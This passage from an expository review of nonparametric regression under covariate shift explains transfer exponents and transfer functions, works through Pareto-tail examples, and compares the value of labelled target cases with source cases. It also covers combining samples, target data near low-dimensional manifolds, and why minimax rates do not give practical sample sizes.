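n^(3/(3 + γ)) + n_T

Ignoring constants, 10,000 source cases are equivalent to 10,000 target cases if γ = 0, 1,000 if γ = 1 and 100 if γ = 3. Target outcomes start to improve the rate once n_T exceeds the equivalent number for the given γ. Covariate records without outcomes do not improve the rate, because Kpotufe and Martinet prove that the limit on the rate holds even for a method that knows both covariate distributions exactly.

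### The transfer function

The transfer exponent does not suit covariates with an unlimited range. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, covers many such cases with the *transfer function*

T(g) = E_target[p_source(X)^(−g)]

T(g) is large if much of the target lies where the source density is low. The threshold g* is the value of g below which T(g) is finite and above which it is infinite.

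The error at x was about (n p(x))^(−2/3), so its average over the target is about n^(−2/3) T(2/3). If g* is above 2/3, this average is finite and the usual rate of n^(−2/3) still holds. If g* is below 2/3, the formula gives an infinite average because it overstates the error where there are almost no source cases. The true curve is bounded, so a sensible method's error there is bounded too. Accounting for this bound gives a rate of n^(−g*), apart from logarithmic factors.

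A worked example uses Pareto distributions, which have heavy tails. With tail index a, the probability of a value above x is (1 + x)^(−a), so a lower index means more extreme values. Let the source have index 2 and the target index b. Then p_source(x) = 2(1 + x)^(−3), and

T(g) = b 2^(−g) ∫ (1 + x)^(3g − b − 1) dx

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. It is finite only if 3g is less than b, so g* = b/3.

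| Target index b | Share of target above x = 9 | g* | Rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
| 1.5 | 3% | 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 1 | 10% | 1/3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 32% | 1/6 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |

For comparison, 1% of the source lies above x = 9.

For b = 1, the slow rate comes from the part of the target where source cases are too far apart to be informative. With 1,000 source cases, n p(x) falls below 1 at about x = 11.6. About 8% of the target lies beyond that point, where neighbouring source cases are typically more than one unit apart and the curve can change a lot between them. Using eight times as many source cases, 8,000, moves the point out to x = 24.2 and halves the share of the target beyond it to 4%.

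The rate can also drop with lighter tails. If both populations have exponential distributions and the target's mean is three times the source's, g* is again 1/3.

### What are labelled target cases worth?

Labelled target cases, whose outcomes are known, are usually expensive to obtain, but a few can replace many source cases. With only a target sample, the transfer function uses the target density in place of the source density, and the boundary in the Pareto example is b/(b + 1). For b = 1, this gives a rate of n_T^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/3) for the source. Ignoring constants, about 460 labelled target cases match 10,000 source cases, and 10,000 labelled target cases match a million source cases. For b = 3, both rates have the exponent −2/3, so the two kinds of case are about equally useful.

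An analyst with both samples could fit a separate model to each and use the better one. When the density ratio is bounded, no method's error falls at a faster rate as the samples grow, though combining the samples can reduce the error by a constant factor. In 2022, Pathak and colleagues found the same limit for a broader class of populations, including some with unbounded density ratios. But that limit applies to the hardest pair of populations in the class. *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation* (Zhou and Yang, 2025) shows that for some pairs, combining the samples gives a faster rate than either sample alone.

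In the paper's example, the target is uniform between 0 and 1 and the source density is a·x^(a−1), so source cases are scarce near 0. For curves with limited slope, combining the two samples improves the rate at which the error shrinks only if a is above 2.5 and the target sample is smaller than the source sample, but not too much smaller. For a = 4, the target sample size n_T has to lie between √n and n, where n is the source sample size, and the combined error is then (n n_T)^(−1/3). The table shows the errors for 10,000 source cases, with all constants set to 1.

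| Labelled target cases | Source alone | Target alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0046 |
| 3,000 | 0.010 | 0.0048 | 0.0032 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |

With 1,000 target cases, combining the two samples gives less than half the error of either sample alone. Matching that error with a single sample would take about 46,000 source cases or 3,200 target cases. Combining them helps because they cover different regions. Below x = 0.29 there are about 290 target cases but only 73 source cases, while above it there are about 710 target cases and more than 9,900 source cases.

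The advantage grows slowly with the sample size. Zhou and Yang ran simulations with 3,000 to 100,000 source cases, in settings where the theory predicts that a tenfold increase in sample size raises the advantage by 10% to 16%. The results were close to this prediction.

Zamolodtchikov gives a more general condition. Combining the source and target samples improves the rate only if one of the two boundary values, g* for the source or its counterpart for the target, is above 2/3, the other is below it, and the sample sizes are in the right proportion. In the Pareto example with source index 2, both values cross 2/3 at b = 2, so combining never improves on the rate of the better separate fit. With source index 5 and target index 3, the values are 1/2 and 3/4, and combining helps if n_T is between n^(2/3) and n.

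*Synergistic Learning in Domain Adaptation with a Known Link* (Xiang, Zhou and Yang, 2026) describes such gains as a division of labour between the samples. It also studies outcomes that differ between source and target in a known way, which goes beyond covariate shift. For example, a car's change of heading is the integral of its turning rate. When w has an upper limit, combining the samples can still improve the convergence rate if the source records turning rates and the target records headings, but not if the roles are reversed.

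An analyst can also choose which target cases to label. Kpotufe and Martinet adapt a procedure that examines the 2k nearest neighbours of each target case in the pooled sample. It selects the case for labelling only if fewer than k of these neighbours are already labelled or chosen for labelling. They repeat this check for a range of values of k. The final classifier has nearly the best possible rate, even if the analyst does not know the transfer exponent.

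### Target cases near a low-dimensional surface

Real target cases often vary in fewer ways than source cases. One person's handwritten digits, for instance, are much more alike than those in a large collection from many people. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, assume that the source fills a space with D dimensions and that the target lies within a small distance ρ of a smooth d-dimensional surface inside it. For curves with limited slope and small ρ, the samples together are worth

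n^((2 + d)/(2 + D)) + n_T

target cases, and the error is this number to the power −2/(2 + d).

If D = 4 and d = 1, 10,000 source cases are as useful as 100 target cases, the same as for a transfer exponent of 3. Adding 900 labelled target cases gives the equivalent of 1,000 target cases and an error of about 0.01, ignoring constants. The distance ρ does not affect the rate if it is below about 0.1, the width of the window over which the method averages. Above that, the target cases are spread more thinly through the larger space, and the error rises to about 0.02 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.045 for ρ = 1.

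Wang and colleagues also consider smoother curves, for which the error falls faster. Their method fits a polynomial to the cases near each point. If ρ is small, the method can estimate d and the smoothness of the curve from the data, but this increases the error bound by a logarithmic factor.

### Why the theorems give no sample size for a real dataset

A rate describes how the error changes as the sample grows, but calculating a sample size also requires the constant that multiplies the rate. This constant depends on quantities the analyst rarely knows, such as the noise and the steepest slope. The constants given in theorems are usually much too large. For a straight line with noise of variance 1, no shift and 1,000 cases, Ma and colleagues prove an upper limit of about 1 on the excess error, whereas the actual excess error of an ordinary least-squares fit is 0.002.

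The measures of overlap are also hard to estimate. The average of p_source(x)^(−g) over any finite sample of target cases is finite for every g, so we can't use a sample to find the g at which the true average becomes infinite, which depends on the extreme tails. If the target with b = 1 had no values above 1,000, for example, the transfer function would be finite for every g, and the theoretical rate would return to n^(−2/3). But the error would start to fall at that rate only with roughly 500 million source cases.

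Each theorem also excludes some common situations. Zamolodtchikov assumes that the probability of a small ball is roughly proportional to the density at its centre, which rules out normal distributions and densities that fall to zero at a point, as in Zhou and Yang's example. For that example, the formulas still give the right exponents where combining helps, but the wrong range of sample sizes. In Xiang and colleagues' own simulations, several gains grew faster or slower than predicted, and some peaked at different sample sizes from those predicted.

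Minimax rates concern the worst relation in a class, and the true relation may be much easier to learn. But the theorems on covariate shift assume no conditional shift, at least in the mean of Y. If there is any, more source data will not remove the resulting error. Labelled target cases are more useful in practice than these rates suggest, because they can also reveal conditional shift. An analyst can also use them to estimate more directly how much source data would help, by training the model on a quarter, a half and all of the source sample and comparing its errors on the labelled target cases.
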